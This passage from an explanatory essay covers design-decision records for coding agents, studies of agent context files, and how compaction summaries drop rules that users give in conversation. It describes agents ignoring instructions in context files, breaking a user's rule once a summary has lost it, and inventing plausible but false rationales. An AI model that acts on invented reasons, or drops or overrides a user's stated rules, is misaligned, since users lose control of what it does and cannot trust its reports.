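The story does not show that writing decisions down is useless. According to Naur, the documents discussed at length the features that the second group failed to use, so the group had at least some of what it needed on paper but failed either to read it or to connect it to the task. A single decision is also much smaller than a theory. "No fixed delay, because every phone would retry at once" fits in a sentence, and an agent that reads it can avoid the mistake without understanding the whole app. But reading that sentence does not enable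 the agent to recognise the same problem elsewhere, such as when it adds a feature that makes every phone upload its logs at midnight.

Horner and Atwood argue in *Design Rationale* that records will always have gaps because the context of a design keeps changing and nobody can analyse every issue it might raise.

### Writing a tidy version afterwards

Parnas and Clements (1986), in *A rational design process*, argue for neat documents even though real design is messy. Nobody derives a program step by step from a perfect statement of requirements. Clients don't know exactly what they want, important facts turn up halfway through, and people make mistakes. But a team can produce the documents that an ideal process would have produced, and correct them as the design changes. Parnas and Clements compare this to mathematics, where the published proof is usually quite different from the first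 one found.

Their title calls this faking it, but the documents are supposed to describe the design accurately. They leave out the order of events, which a maintainer rarely needs. They include the alternatives the team considered and the reasons for rejecting them, so a reader gets the most useful parts of an IBIS record without the transcript of the argument.

A designer who records the reasoning after making the choice no longer has to classify half-formed ideas or interrupt the design. But recording it still takes work, which now comes when the problem feels finished and the next one is waiting. The designer may also write down a tidy reason instead of the real one. If the user rejected a fixed delay mainly because an old app of hers had once crashed a server, but she later writes "industry best practice", an agent that checks whether the reason still applies will check the wrong thing.

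A human designer can usually reconstruct last week's reasoning, at least roughly, but a coding agent has to write its account before compaction removes the discussion or the session ends, or else work from a saved transcript. The best time to write it is probably just after the user agrees to a choice, when the alternatives are settled and still in the context window.

### Generating explanations on demand

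In *Generative Design Rationale*, Gruber and Russell (1995) questioned whether designers should write explanations at all. They studied what information people use to explain a design and concluded that it may not be enough for designers to take structured notes that readers look up later, an approach they called "record and replay". Whoever writes the notes has to guess what readers will ask. They proposed that software should instead build explanations on request, using general background knowledge and whatever information the designers captured along the way.

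When the chapter was written in 1992, somebody would have had to encode the background knowledge by hand. Language models now supply much of it. If the user asked on Friday why the retry function was so long, an agent could recognise exponential backoff and jitter in the code and correctly explain what they are for, even if nobody had recorded anything on Monday.

But this would only explain why someone might choose backoff. The explanation would be the same whether the user had considered a fixed delay and rejected it, or the agent had picked backoff by habit and she had never noticed. Switching to a fixed delay would reverse her decision only in the first case. The agent also could not tell from the code that the 30% was arbitrary, and it might invent a plausible reason for it. Gruber and Russell's proposal still relies on some information from the time of the design. For an agent, this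 could be a short record of what the user rejected, the reason she gave, and whether she or the agent made the choice. The agent can fill in most of the rest from general knowledge about servers.

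## Why recorded reasoning goes out of date and unread

Suppose the user did write a short note on Monday, recording the fixed delay she rejected, her reason, and that she had approved the choice herself. The note protects the decision only if someone opens it on Friday and it still matches the code. Researchers have tested in several experiments whether such notes help people who are already reading them, but they know much less about whether anyone would open one unprompted or correct it later.

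### What readers want to know

In 1996, Karsenty gave designers documents explaining the reasons behind an earlier design and looked at the questions they asked while reusing it. Sutcliffe and Ryan report in *Assessing the usability and efficiency of Design Rationale* that the documents answered 41% of these questions, such as why the original designers had made a choice and what else they could have chosen. The unanswered questions included some about interface properties and how the design carried out its functions.

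Many of the unanswered questions were therefore about how the thing worked, which a document about reasons was unlikely to cover. Kuffner and Ullman (1990) found that blueprints and specifications also lacked some of the information practising engineers looked for when modifying existing designs. A coding agent can fill many such gaps by reading the code.

It is unclear how far Karsenty's percentages apply to software. Sutcliffe and Ryan say the documents were about a mechanical engineering problem, but Falessi, Cantone and Becker (2006), in *Documenting Design Decision Rationale to Improve Individual and Team Design Decision Making*, say the study was about maintaining a nine-month-old software project.

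### Whether reasons help people change a system

Falessi and colleagues knew of only one earlier laboratory test of performance, by Bratthall, Johansson and Regnell in 2000. Seventeen people from industry and universities worked out what a set of realistic changes would affect in two complex embedded systems (software built into a device). Some had a document, written after the fact, that explained why the system was built as it was. Those with the document were significantly faster and more accurate on one system, but the results for the other were inconclusive.

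Falessi and colleagues ran a larger experiment with fifty master's students in Rome. They used a method that scores how important each objective is and how well each option meets it. An option's total is the sum of importance times fit. Here is how that might look for the retry decision, with invented scores:

| Objective | Importance | Fixed delay | Backoff with jitter | Fixed delay, after the server limits retries |
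|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protects a recovering server | 5 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Gets fresh data soon after an outage | 2 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Keeps the code short | 1 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **9** | **18** | **24** |

Unlike a QOC table, this record shows how much each criterion mattered, so an agent could not conclude that an option is better just because it has two small advantages. It is also easier to maintain. When the server team limits retries on Thursday, only one score changes, and if the user later cares more about short code, only the importance column changes. In a training session, students took an average of seventeen minutes to write such a record and three minutes to update it after the requirements changed.

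In the experiment, each student took over two design decisions for a fictional hospital system. The requirements had changed, and the original designers had supposedly left. Each student got the full record for one decision and only the outcome for the other. Students chose correctly 86% of the time with the record and 64% without it, and took about as long either way. For one of the ten decisions, nobody without the record chose correctly.

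The students then met in teams of five to agree on their decisions. Of the nine teams that Falessi and colleagues analysed, six got the right result with records and only one did without them. The gap is probably so wide because each team's result combined five decisions. If five people are each right 64% of the time, independently of one another, all five will be right about 11% of the time (0.64⁵), which is the share of teams that succeeded without records. The same calculation for 86% gives 47%. The teams with records did better, at 67%, but with nine teams the difference could be chance. An agent that revisits dozens of earlier choices during one job also becomes less likely to get them all right as the number of choices grows, so even a modest improvement on each choice could matter a lot.

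The experiment probably overstates how much the records help, though. Falessi and colleagues counted the most common choice as correct, and it was always also the one they judged most useful. Students with the record could see usefulness scores, which made it easier for them to reach the same judgement. They had also received eleven hours of training, which few developers will get before reading a colleague's notes.

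### Which reasons to keep

A full record may be more than readers need. *The Value of Design Rationale Information* (Falessi, Briand and colleagues, 2013) reported two experiments with 75 master's students. The value of a piece of information depended on its type and the reader's task. Keeping only the items that readers would probably need cut the record by about half.

*Value-Based Design Decision Rationale Documentation* (Falessi, Cantone and Kruchten, 2008) suggests choosing those items in advance by multiplying the probability of each expected use by its benefit, then dividing by the effort of recording the information that use needs. A note that takes two minutes to write and has a one-in-twenty chance of saving two hours saves six minutes on average, three times as long as it took to write. The probability is hard to guess, but the formula at least shows why a two-line note about retries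 can be worth writing when a two-page one is not.

Architects' notes tend to omit what someone reopening a decision would most want to see. *A Survey of Architecture Design Rationale* (Tang, Ali Babar and colleagues, 2008) covered 81 software designers and architects with an average of 17 years in the industry. The table shows the share who chose one of the top two points on a five-point scale.

| Kind of reason | Important | Often used in reasoning | Often documented |
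|---|---|---|---|
| Constraints on the design | 88% | 88% | 83% |
| Assumptions | 74% | 64% | 79% |
| Trade-offs between alternatives | 64% | 64% | 49% |
| Weaknesses of the design | 62% | 56% | 36% |

About 36% of the architects surveyed said they seldom or never document the options they discard. The figure for assumptions is more encouraging, because a decision is often worth reopening when an assumption behind it no longer holds. But these figures are self-reported, and architects who care about documentation were probably more likely to answer. Only 10% of respondents gave uselessness as a reason for not recording their reasoning, while 60% cited a lack of time or budget.

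### Erosion and drift

A record that is complete when written can also become misleading later. In *Foundations for the Study of Software Architecture*, Perry and Wolf (1992) distinguished two ways a system departs from its design. Architectural erosion comes from violating the architecture and makes the system more brittle. Architectural drift comes from insensitivity to the architecture, when people add parts that break no rule but don't fit the overall form, and it makes the system less coherent and harder to adapt. Later writers often use "erosion" for both. *Understanding Architecture Erosion* (2021), for example, applies it to any divergence between the intended and the implemented architecture.

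If the agent restores the fixed delay on Friday, that is erosion. Drift would look more harmless. Over the next few months, three new features each get their own version of backoff. One triples the wait, another has no cap, and the third uses a library with different jitter. All three obey the rule against fixed delays, but a newcomer can no longer tell which version is intended. Perry and Wolf thought drift makes erosion more likely, because people more easily violate an architecture they can't see clearly. An agent that finds four retry schemes in one app has a good reason to unify them, and might well pick the simplest.

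The record stops matching the code in much the same way. Suppose the record describes a function in the networking folder with a sixteen-minute cap. In March, the user raises the cap to thirty minutes to save battery. In April, an agent moves the function into a shared library. In June, the user adds a "refresh now" button that retries immediately, since a person is waiting. Each change is sensible and seems too small to need a new record, and the tests pass every time because no test compares the code with the record. By July, the record gives the wrong cap, points to a file that no longer exists and omits an exception. The main decision still holds, but a reader who spots the wrong cap cannot know that.

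### Nygard's decision record

Nygard designed the architecture decision record to be small enough to maintain. In his article for Cognitect, he wrote that nobody reads large documents or keeps them up to date. Each of his records covers one significant decision in one or two pages. The team stores it with the code and gives it a number that it never reuses. A record of Monday's decision might look like this:

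- **Title:** ADR 7: Exponential backoff for failed fetches
- **Context:** Phones fetch data every fifteen minutes. If they retry after a fixed delay, they all contact the server within the same minute after an outage.
- **Decision:** We will double the wait after each failure, up to sixteen minutes, and vary it by up to 30%.
- **Status:** Accepted
- **Consequences:** The server has time to recover. Some phones will wait about sixteen minutes for data after it is back. The retry code is longer.

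Nygard wanted writers to describe the context neutrally and include bad consequences, which would fill part of the gap that the survey of architects found. But his format has no field for rejected alternatives, so the fixed delay appears in this example only because the writer happened to mention it in the context.

Because a team supersedes old records instead of editing them, each one remains an accurate account of what the team decided at the time. A reader only has to check whether a later record has replaced it, instead of checking every sentence against the code. This works well for a deliberate reversal, such as a switch to a fixed delay after the server limits retries. It does little about the changes in March, April and June, because nobody thought of them as decisions, so the record's status would still be "Accepted".

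A record's age is a poor substitute for a status that someone maintains when judging whether a decision still applies. *Record architecture decisions* (2017), from a British government software project, has the status "Accepted" but appears under a warning that the page "may be out of date". A record that nobody is supposed to edit will eventually get such a warning even if the decision still holds.

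Decision records also tend to cover only large choices. *Lore* (2026) points out that they explain why a team chose one database over another, but not how a particular module came to handle retries. A team that followed the usual practice might never have written ADR 7.

### How many teams keep them up

Buchgeher, Schöberl and colleagues (2023), in *Using Architecture Decision Records in Open Source Projects*, searched GitHub and found 921 repositories with at least one decision record. The number had grown every year but was still low. Most used Nygard's template, and about half contained only one to five records. Buchgeher and colleagues think these teams tried the idea without fully adopting it. *Context Matters* (2026) goes further and takes the figure as a sign that many teams give up after a pilot.

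The count alone can't show that teams abandoned recording their decisions. A small project may have made only three architectural decisions, and many repositories will have started recently because adoption is rising. To measure abandonment, someone would have to check whether teams kept making significant decisions after they stopped recording them.

*Architecture Decision Records* (Santana Junior, Figueiredo and colleagues, 2026) examined about 5,800 records from the same 921 repositories. About 63% had the status "accepted" or an equivalent from the start, which the researchers take to mean that the records bypassed the deliberation they should capture. Some of these teams may have discussed the decision elsewhere and written it up afterwards, much as Parnas and Clements recommended. Most correlations between record-keeping and measures of project quality, such as how quickly a team resolves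 issues, were small.

In *Evaluating Large Language Models for Detecting Architectural Decision Violations*, Su, Bakhtin and colleagues (2026) checked decision records against code. They started with 1,235 records from the larger projects in Buchgeher's collection, which dates from January 2022. When they looked for the files again, only 980 were still in the same place. Teams had moved, renamed or deleted the other fifth, so any code comment that pointed to one of those files would now contain a broken reference.

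Su and colleagues then had language models compare 1,317 individual decisions with the projects' code. The models labelled 58.2% as followed and 17.1% as not followed, and could not judge the remaining 24.7% from code alone. The 17.1% includes decisions for which the models found no evidence either way, so it is not a count of broken decisions. The models normally saw only the five code excerpts that best matched each decision, and some of the decisions were only proposals that the team may never have carried out. The 24.7% matters for anyone who hopes to keep records current automatically, because it includes decisions about costs and working practices that leave no trace in the code.

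Having only a few records may discourage people from reading them. Eight months after Sutcliffe and Ryan taught QOC to a group of software designers, none of the seven who replied had used it. Most of their work was extending existing software, which is when old reasons should be most useful, but they had none to consult. Sutcliffe and Ryan suggest that a company might need to start with a library of rationales large enough to be worth searching.

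### Four causes of decay

**Missing reasons** are the problem with the most direct experimental evidence. The students in Rome made worse choices when they knew what had been decided earlier but not why, and Bratthall and colleagues found a similar effect on one of their two systems. Without the reason, a developer also can't tell when the record needs to change.

If **a record isn't linked to the code**, someone can edit a function without learning that a record about it exists. In experiments, people who had links between a system's architecture and its code were better at identifying what a change would affect. This supports the point only indirectly, because those links lead to parts of the design and not to the reasons for it.

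**Nothing prompts anyone to read the record**, so it can go unread even when it is good and easy to find. Falessi, Cantone and Kruchten observe that people making decisions don't know which rationale would be useful to read, or for what. Nothing in the session that built messaging between agents suggested that anyone had ruled it out. The experiments with students and engineers can't test this cause, because the researchers gave participants the record along with the task.

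The evidence that records go out of date because they have **no owner to update them** is only observational. Buchgeher and colleagues found that in repositories that used records more systematically, two or more people wrote them over a longer period, but larger projects may simply have both more people and more decisions. Maintaining a record, like writing one, mostly benefits someone other than the person doing the work. AI tools could reduce that work. *What Will Remain Human in Software Architecture?* (van Heesch, Zimmermann and Kohls, 2026) reports that some practitioners in its focus group already use them to maintain decision records as the code changes. Uncorrected errors also discourage reading, since a developer who has found one record wrong has less reason to open the next.

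## Decision records written by and for coding agents

An agent can draft a decision record in seconds, and a later session can read it before changing the code. Barba (2026), in *Reproducibility in the Age of Agentic AI*, argues that this removes the main obstacle to good record-keeping. For more than a decade, Barba had urged researchers to keep such records, with modest success, because the benefit came years after the work. Now the agent does most of the writing, and the developer benefits the next time she uses the agent. If Barba is right, this mostly removes the mismatch Grudin described between those who do the work and those who benefit from it.

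Of the four causes of decay, a missing link to the code is the easiest for an agent to fix, because it can save the record and the code change together in one Git commit. The agent can also update the record whenever it edits the code, and a harness can load the record automatically. Missing reasons are harder to fix, because the agent can only record a reason that came up during the work or invent one.

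### Reasons in commit messages

*Lore* proposes keeping decision records in commit messages. It uses a standard Git feature called trailers, which are labelled lines at the end of a message. Monday's commit might have these:

- **Constraint:** All phones fetch data every fifteen minutes.
- **Rejected:** Fixed sixty-second delay, because every phone would retry within the same minute.
- **Confidence:** High.
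- **Directive:** Do not shorten this function by restoring a fixed delay.
- **Not-tested:** Whether 30% is the right amount of jitter.

Before editing a file, an agent runs a command that loads the file's decision history. Another command lists constraints that may be out of date.

Every commit needs a message anyway, so this format also suits choices that seem too small for a separate document. A commit message would have recorded the longer cap in March, though a later agent would find both caps in the history and have to infer that the second replaced the first. A decision to leave something alone produces no commit, so it would not be recorded.

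The paper reports no measurements. It proposes a six-month trial in which two teams would work on the same project, one with Lore and one without, and the researchers would count how often someone suggests an approach that the team has already rejected. The paper argues against the objection that Lore creates extra work, because agents already have the reasoning in context and people only need to review what the agents write. It acknowledges that people may approve poor entries without reading them.

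### Storing the conversation itself

A message written at commit time leaves out whatever the agent did not think worth including. Guo's tool Rekal, described in *Why Git Is the Memory Solution for the Agentic Development Lifecycle* (2026), avoids this by saving the conversation automatically after each commit. It removes secrets from the session, then stores what the user and the agent wrote, which tools the agent used, which files it touched, and the commit's identifier. It does not store the changed code, because Git already has it. It also marks the points where the user interrupted to correct the agent, and ranks those higher in searches.

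Guo's worked example closely resembles Monday's decision. An engineer interrupts an agent with "don't retry on a fixed delay — it stampedes the downstream on recovery", and the agent switches to exponential backoff with jitter. When questions about this code come up later in the week, the agent follows a written set of instructions, which Guo calls a router, to decide where to look:

- **What the code does now:** The agent reads the code and ignores the ledger, since an old conversation may describe code that has changed.
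- **How a whole system fits together:** The agent reads a map of the system that a model generated from the project's files.
- **A specific point, such as whether retries should use a fixed delay:** The agent searches for the session that dealt with it, and uses the result only if the match is strong enough.
- **Why the team chose one option over another:** The agent gathers passages from many sessions, looking for words such as "because" and "rejected". A model combines them into one account and cites the passage and commit behind each claim.

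Guo tested these methods on 15 real questions from each of two projects. A language model scored the text each method retrieved as 1 if it was enough to answer the question, 0.5 if it was partly enough and 0 if it was not enough. The table shows the average scores for one project, a production system with about 50,000 lines of code.

| Method | All questions | Broad | Specific | Why |
|---|---|---|---|---|
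| Map of the system | 0.53 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 1.00 |
| One search of past sessions | 0.07 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.33 |
| Map plus strong matches from past sessions | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.42 | 0.83 |
| Account combined from many sessions | 0.83 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.50 |

Guo emphasises the 0.83 average across all fifteen questions, but on the "why" questions, the method designed for them scored only 0.50, while the map, which isn't meant to contain reasons, scored 1.00. Judging by the averages, there were only three "why" questions, so neither score is strong evidence.

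Guo concludes that the main limit is what gets recorded, rather than how well it can be searched. Apart from questions that went to the wrong method, Guo traces every failure to an answer that nobody had put into words during a session. If the agent chose 30% jitter without comment, no search will find the reason. This seems right, but it rests on a few questions that Guo put to Guo's own tool, and in one test the limit was search. The ledger contained a team's reasons for choosing one processing engine over another, but the system failed to explain the choice after a search on four terms and succeeded after it gathered thirty relevant passages.

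Like Claude Code's saved transcripts, the ledger also helps only if something prompts the agent to search it.

### Asking the user before writing code

One way to capture more reasoning is to ask the programmer for it. In *Decision-Oriented Programming with Aporia*, Kasibatla, Pierce and colleagues (2026) present Aporia, a tool that questions the programmer before an agent writes any code. The programmer enters a goal, and Aporia shows yes-or-no questions five at a time, each with arguments for both answers and links to the relevant code. For the retry function, one question might be "Should the wait grow after each failure?"

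Each answer goes into a list called the Decision Bank, along with any comment the programmer adds. She can edit or withdraw an entry at any time, and can add decisions that Aporia didn't ask about. An agent writes a set of tests for each entry. Another agent then uses the Bank to write the code, and Aporia runs the tests to check it.

Fourteen programmers each added one feature to a conference-management website with Aporia and another with Claude Code, spending 25 minutes on each. Both tools used Claude Sonnet 4.6. Afterwards, without looking at the code, they described the rules their software enforced. With Aporia, 4.7% of the rules they described contradicted the code, compared with 12.1% with Claude Code. They also made about three times as many decisions with Aporia.

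The study measured whether programmers knew what their software did. That matters because a user can't object when an agent reverses a choice she never noticed. But each task was a single design session, so the results don't show whether an agent would keep to the decisions a week later.

The tests would probably help most by then, since a good one would fail if an agent restored the fixed delay, even if the agent had never read the Bank. However, 11 of the 14 programmers said they didn't always engage with the tests, so they could easily miss one that misrepresents a decision. Aporia sometimes found flaws in its own tests but left them unfixed to avoid changing what the programmer had decided. It also can't record a decision that no test can check.

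The Bank is better at recording choices than reasons, because the comment is optional and the agent supplies the arguments. One participant admitted to "just kind of clicking yes" on some questions. Such an entry looks the same as a considered one and includes an argument the programmer may never have weighed.

### Logging choices that nobody discussed

Aporia can only record a choice that it or the developer identifies in advance. *AssumptionMiner* (Wu, 2026) starts from the finished code. A model compares the code with the developer's request, lists every design choice that the request did not require, and names a realistic alternative for each. The tool saves each choice with its category, a rationale, the alternatives and the lines of code it affects. The developer can review this list as soon as the code is ready. If she changes an entry, the tool rewrites only the lines linked to it.

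The list could catch the 30% jitter, a figure the user never asked for, by showing it to her alongside alternatives such as 10% or 50%. If she confirmed it, it would become her decision as well as the agent's.

Wu tested the tool on 180 short programming tasks with 676 assumptions in a reference list. The best combination of open models had an F1 score of 0.82 when it had to find an assumption of the right category, such as error handling, but 0.66 when it also had to identify the actual choice. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of assumptions the tool found with the share of its reports that were correct. GPT-4o wrote the reference list, and people checked it for only 30 of the tasks. Current models would probably score higher, but the programs averaged 11 lines, and a real project is much harder to search.

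Some of the errors were inventions. In one case, a model reported that login tokens expire after an hour, when the code had no expiry. A later agent that took this for a decision would be worse off than one with no record. Wu scored the choices and their locations but not the reasons recorded for them, so the study can't show whether those reasons were true.

Changing one choice could also break others. When the tool rewrote only the affected lines, about 17% of the results were no longer valid programs, mostly because another choice depended on the old code. When a model edited the full code, every result was valid, but the edits were larger.

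### How well context files match the code

*Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?* (Ghimire and Damian, 2026) describes context files as the most common way to configure a coding agent for a project. It checks the architectural claims in such files across 3,346 open-source projects.

The files were usually accurate about where things are. Ghimire and Damian estimate that only 2.2% of 41,090 references to files and folders were wrong. They also tracked initially correct references for a median of 1.7 months, during which 2.6% went out of date. Of these outdated references, 61% were corrected, mostly in the same commit that changed the code. The rest had been wrong for a median of 59 days when the study ended.

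Someone does seem to maintain these files, but agents may not be the reason. In projects where both kinds of file contained such references, README files, which are written for people, went out of date at about the same rate.

Rules were less reliable. Ghimire and Damian could check 184 rules about which parts of a program may use which other parts or libraries. The code already violated 33 of them (18%) on the day they were written, and nearly all of those were still violated at the end of the study. In 26 of the 33 cases, all the offending code was older than the project's first context file.

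A rule can still be in force when existing code breaks it. In one file for agents, a team banned imports of a certain interface library because it was removing the library. The code imported the library in 132 places when the team wrote the rule and in 74 at the end of the study, so the team was carrying out its decision. An agent that trusted the code over the file might conclude that the rule no longer applied and add another import. Ghimire and Damian suggest that a file should state the goal, the current exceptions and the direction of change.

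Context files also tend to leave out reasons. Ghimire and Damian cite a census of popular GitHub projects in which 74% of the instructions to agents had no stated reason.

### How often agents follow context files

*Do They Do as They Are Told?* (Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues, 2026) compared agents' commits with the context files in force at the time. One language model extracted instructions from 621 versions of these files. For each instruction whose effects would be visible in a commit, another model wrote a small program to check whether it was followed. This left 2,053 instructions with both a working program and at least one relevant commit.

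On average, agents followed an instruction in 59.8% of the relevant commits, but few instructions were near that average. Agents always followed 54.4% of the instructions and never followed 37.3%. Small samples exaggerate this split, because half the instructions had three or fewer relevant commits. But even among instructions with at least five, 86% were either always or never followed.

The figures are rough because many of the checking programs were faulty. One of the researchers inspected 94 of them and found that only 67 correctly checked their instruction. The most common fault was to treat an example in the file, such as a particular filename, as a requirement, which makes agents look less obedient than they are. Other programs reported compliance whenever they found nothing to check, which makes agents look more obedient than they are if an irrelevant commit gets through the filter.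 The programs also checked whole files rather than just the agent's changes, so an agent could fail because of code that was there before it started.

Ghimire and Damian's results look much better for agents. Of 7,480 later commits to code covered by a dependency rule, only 14 added a confirmed violation. Five of those were among the 1,728 commits that showed signs of an agent's help. That rate is slightly higher than for the other commits, but there are too few violations to tell whether the difference is real.

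The two results are compatible. An agent can obey a ban on a library by doing nothing, and most tasks give it no reason to use that library, but an instruction to add a test with every change requires work each time. Monday's rule against fixed delays is also a ban, but Friday's request to tidy the code gives the agent a reason to break it. Neither study examines such cases separately.

### Working out the reasons afterwards

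If nobody recorded the reason for a decision at the time, an agent has to reconstruct it from other sources, such as commit messages and issue reports. In *Recovering Fine-Grained Code Change Rationale from Multiple Software Artifacts*, Sun, Saha and colleagues (2026) traced the reasons for 63 commits in five Java projects. Developers mainly used commit messages to state the goal of a change. They more often explained why it was needed and described the alternatives in issue reports and pull requests.

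In one project, for example, the developers wrote in a commit message only that they were dropping support for a network feature. The feature could crash the program on some Android phones, but that explanation was in two issue reports, one of which also listed the workarounds they had considered.

Sun and colleagues built Argus, a tool that picks out sentences about the goal, the need and the alternatives, then summarises them. It found 93.2% of the relevant sentences, but only 51.4% of the sentences it picked were relevant. The summaries still scored well for accuracy against reference versions, and 12 Java programmers found them useful. Even the wrongly chosen sentences came from the source, so a reader could check them there.

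Argus would find nothing about Monday's decision, because the user discussed it only with her agent. A model might then invent a plausible reason. An experiment in *Capturing Design Intent Before The Code* (Krijgsman, Maillette de Buy Wenniger and Maathuis, 2026) gives some idea of the result. The researchers gave their system only the original problem descriptions from ten decision records in Microsoft's Semantic Kernel project, and it wrote its own record for each, with a decision and alternatives.

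A more capable model judged that four of the ten generated decisions matched the team's and that the other six were different but justifiable. The alternatives diverged from the team's in eight cases and partly overlapped in two. The system used a small model and was proposing decisions rather than trying to recover the team's, so these figures are not an error rate for reconstructed reasons. But the judge found none of the decisions incoherent, so a reader could not have spotted the six that differed just by checking whether they made sense. Neither this experiment nor the Argus study measured how often a model invents a reason when the true one is missing.

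New records can have the same problem. People might approve records they don't understand, and Barba's answer is that the developer must check them, since "a decision record you did not reason through records nothing you know". If the agent wrongly wrote on Monday that backoff saves battery, and the user approved the note without reading it, a later agent would check the wrong reason, just as it would with a designer's tidied-up account. Quoting the user and linking to the conversation would make such a mistake easier to catch. Labeling any reason the agent inferred would also help.

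### When there is too much to read

Because agents can write records with little effort, there is also more to read. The context files that Voria and colleagues collected had a median length of 638 words, but the longest had more than 16,000. Ghimire and Damian cite earlier work that found these files keep growing because people rarely delete old instructions. An agent that logged every choice would make them much longer. Wu's tasks averaged almost four assumptions per 11 lines of code, and at that rate a system of 50,000 lines would have more than 17,000 assumptions.

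An agent could keep most of these entries out of its prompt and retrieve only a few at a time, but irrelevant ones can worsen its answers. In a separate test with 12 questions, Guo's map of the system scored 0.63 by itself. When Guo added the past sessions that the search returned, the score fell to 0.29. A filter that admitted only strong matches raised it to 0.50, mainly by rejecting 11 of the 12 results. With so few questions, the exact scores are unreliable, but the drop from 0.63 to 0.29 is large.

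Somebody therefore still has to choose which decisions go in the file the agent always reads. That means guessing which ones will be useful later, and having to make that guess is what made people reluctant to write records in the first place. For the retry function, one line would probably be enough: "No fixed retry delay: after an outage, every phone would hit the server at once (user's decision)." The cap, the jitter and the rest of the discussion can stay in the commit message, where an agent can look them up if it needs to change them.

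## How compaction loses the rules a user has set

A rule in Claude Code's main context file survives compaction, but users give many of their rules in conversation, often halfway through a job. Suppose that on Monday, while the agent was writing the retry code, the user told it, "Don't touch the login code, another team is rewriting it," but didn't put this rule in any file. On Friday, in the same session, she asks the agent to tidy up the app's networking code, which includes the code that sends login requests. If the harness has compacted the session since Monday, her rule will still be in the agent's context only if the summary includes it.

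### One compaction, step by step

Anthropic's *Compaction*, a guide for developers who build their own agents on Claude, describes a service that works like this:

- **Trigger:** The service counts the tokens in the conversation, which are the words and pieces of words that a model reads. By default, it starts a compaction when the count passes 150,000, about the length of a long novel.
- **Prompt:** It asks the model for a summary. The default prompt gives the purpose as continuity, "so you can continue to make progress towards solving the task", and suggests including the current state, next steps and lessons learned. It doesn't mention rules.
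- **Summary:** The model writes the summary. On Wednesday, it might write that retry handling is finished, that the tests pass, and that the next step is to save the last successful fetch so that the app works offline.
- **Fresh context:** The service drops everything before the summary, and the agent carries on from there.

Wednesday's summary is accurate and contains what the agent needs for the offline feature, but it leaves out the rule about the login code. The agent can't notice the omission because the text it would need to check the summary against is no longer in its context.

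The next compaction can't restore the missing rule either. *RECAP* (2026) explains that the agent then summarises its current context, which consists of the previous summary and whatever has happened since. Unless the user repeats the rule or the agent comes across it in a file, it is lost for the rest of the session.

According to Anthropic's *Compaction overview*, developers can keep the most recent turns word for word and summarise only the older ones. This would protect something the user said on Wednesday morning but not something they said on Monday. Developers can also replace the default prompt if its summaries leave out something the agent needs later, though they may not discover the omission until the agent has broken a rule. Anthropic notes that Claude Code re-reads up to five files after a compaction, which restores some information about the code but not what the user said in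 conversation.

### Why summaries leave rules out

Salle and colleagues suggest that summaries lose rules because the model writing them keeps what is needed to continue the task, and the rules are needed only to continue it correctly. If Wednesday's summary left out which files the agent was editing, the agent would get stuck almost immediately. But it could build the whole offline feature even if the summary left out the rule that the login code is off limits.

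A better prompt does not fully solve this. Salle and colleagues ran their experiments in OpenCode, an open-source harness, with a prompt that explicitly asked for constraints that should persist, but those constraints were often missing from the summaries.

Space in a summary is also limited. Wang and colleagues found that summaries barely grow as the history they replace gets longer. In one of their tests, a model wrote an average of 672 tokens to summarise a history of about 10,000 tokens, and 857 tokens for one of about 100,000. The longer history has ten times as much material to fit into nearly the same space, which leaves less room for a one-line rule.

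Compaction is also more likely to lose a rule from early in the session, because the request for a summary comes at the very end. Wang and colleagues inserted rules at different points in a set of histories of about 100,000 tokens. The summaries kept 36% of the rules near the start, 57% of those in the middle and 80% of those near the end. When the researchers halved the histories, retention near the start rose to 59%, while retention near the end hardly changed. This suggests that retention depends on the distance between the rule and the request.

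Training may not correct the problem. Developers can include compaction when they train an agent, but *RECAP* points out that the reward usually depends on whether the whole run succeeds, so it gives only indirect feedback on each summary. If breaking a rule doesn't affect the result, a summary that omits the rule earns the same reward as one that keeps it.

Many evaluations would miss the loss for the same reason. *CompAct-Bench* (2026), for example, takes successful runs, compacts them partway through and checks whether the agent can still complete the task. An agent that had forgotten about the login code could pass. In Salle and colleagues' experiments, GPT-5.4 scored no worse in runs with sixteen or more compactions, even though its summaries on one benchmark omitted more than half of the rules on average.

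### Counting the missing rules

That benchmark was ProgramBench, which gives an agent a program that it can run but not read, along with the program's documentation. The agent has to write a new program that behaves the same way. It must follow three rules: don't copy the original program, don't use the internet, and make the new program an original work rather than a wrapper around the old one. These rules appear only in the first message.

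Salle and colleagues used a language model to check each summary separately for each of the three rules. The first summary in a run was missing 0.92 rules on average, the tenth 1.93, the fifteenth 2.41 and the thirtieth 2.65. One of the researchers checked 110 summaries without seeing the model's results and mostly agreed with them. Where they differed, the model had usually counted a missing rule as present, so the true losses are probably slightly higher.

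The models differed enormously:

| Model | Rules missing from the average summary (of 3) | Summaries missing at least one rule | Summaries missing all three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.51 | 43% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.76 | 90% | 25% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 2.73 | 99% | 80% |

Some of the rise in the averages from 0.92 to 2.65 probably reflects which models were still compacting, rather than models losing more rules as a run goes on. When Salle and colleagues set the harness to compact at 160,000 tokens, Claude Opus 4.6 compacted about five times per run across their benchmarks, compared with 15 times for GPT-5.4 and 28 for GPT-5.3-Codex. The averages for later compactions therefore come disproportionately from the two OpenAI models, which drop more rules to begin with.

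The losses also grew more slowly than the first compaction would suggest. On average, 0.92 of the three rules were missing after one compaction and 1.93 after ten. The first figure means that each rule had about a 69% chance of surviving (1 − 0.92/3). If every rule had the same chance at each later compaction, regardless of what had happened before, its chance of surviving all ten would be 0.69¹⁰, or about 2.5%, and about 2.9 of the three rules would be missing by the end. Under that assumption, roughly 1.93 rules would already be missing after the third compaction.

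The likely explanation is that some rules are much more durable than others. If two-thirds of them had a 50% chance of surviving each compaction and the other third always survived, then on average one rule in three would be missing after the first compaction and almost exactly two in three after the tenth. This is close to what Salle and colleagues found. The fragile rules disappear early, so the ones that remain are mostly durable.

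Part of this durability comes from the model, since Claude Opus 4.6 never dropped all three rules from a summary. A rule may also become safer once a summary has included it. The first summariser has to pick the rule out of a very long history, but the next may find it near the top of a short document, under a heading such as "Instructions", and can copy it. If so, a rule is most likely to be lost in the first compaction, and a user who has time to check only one summary would benefit most from checking the first.

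### What compaction drops from real sessions

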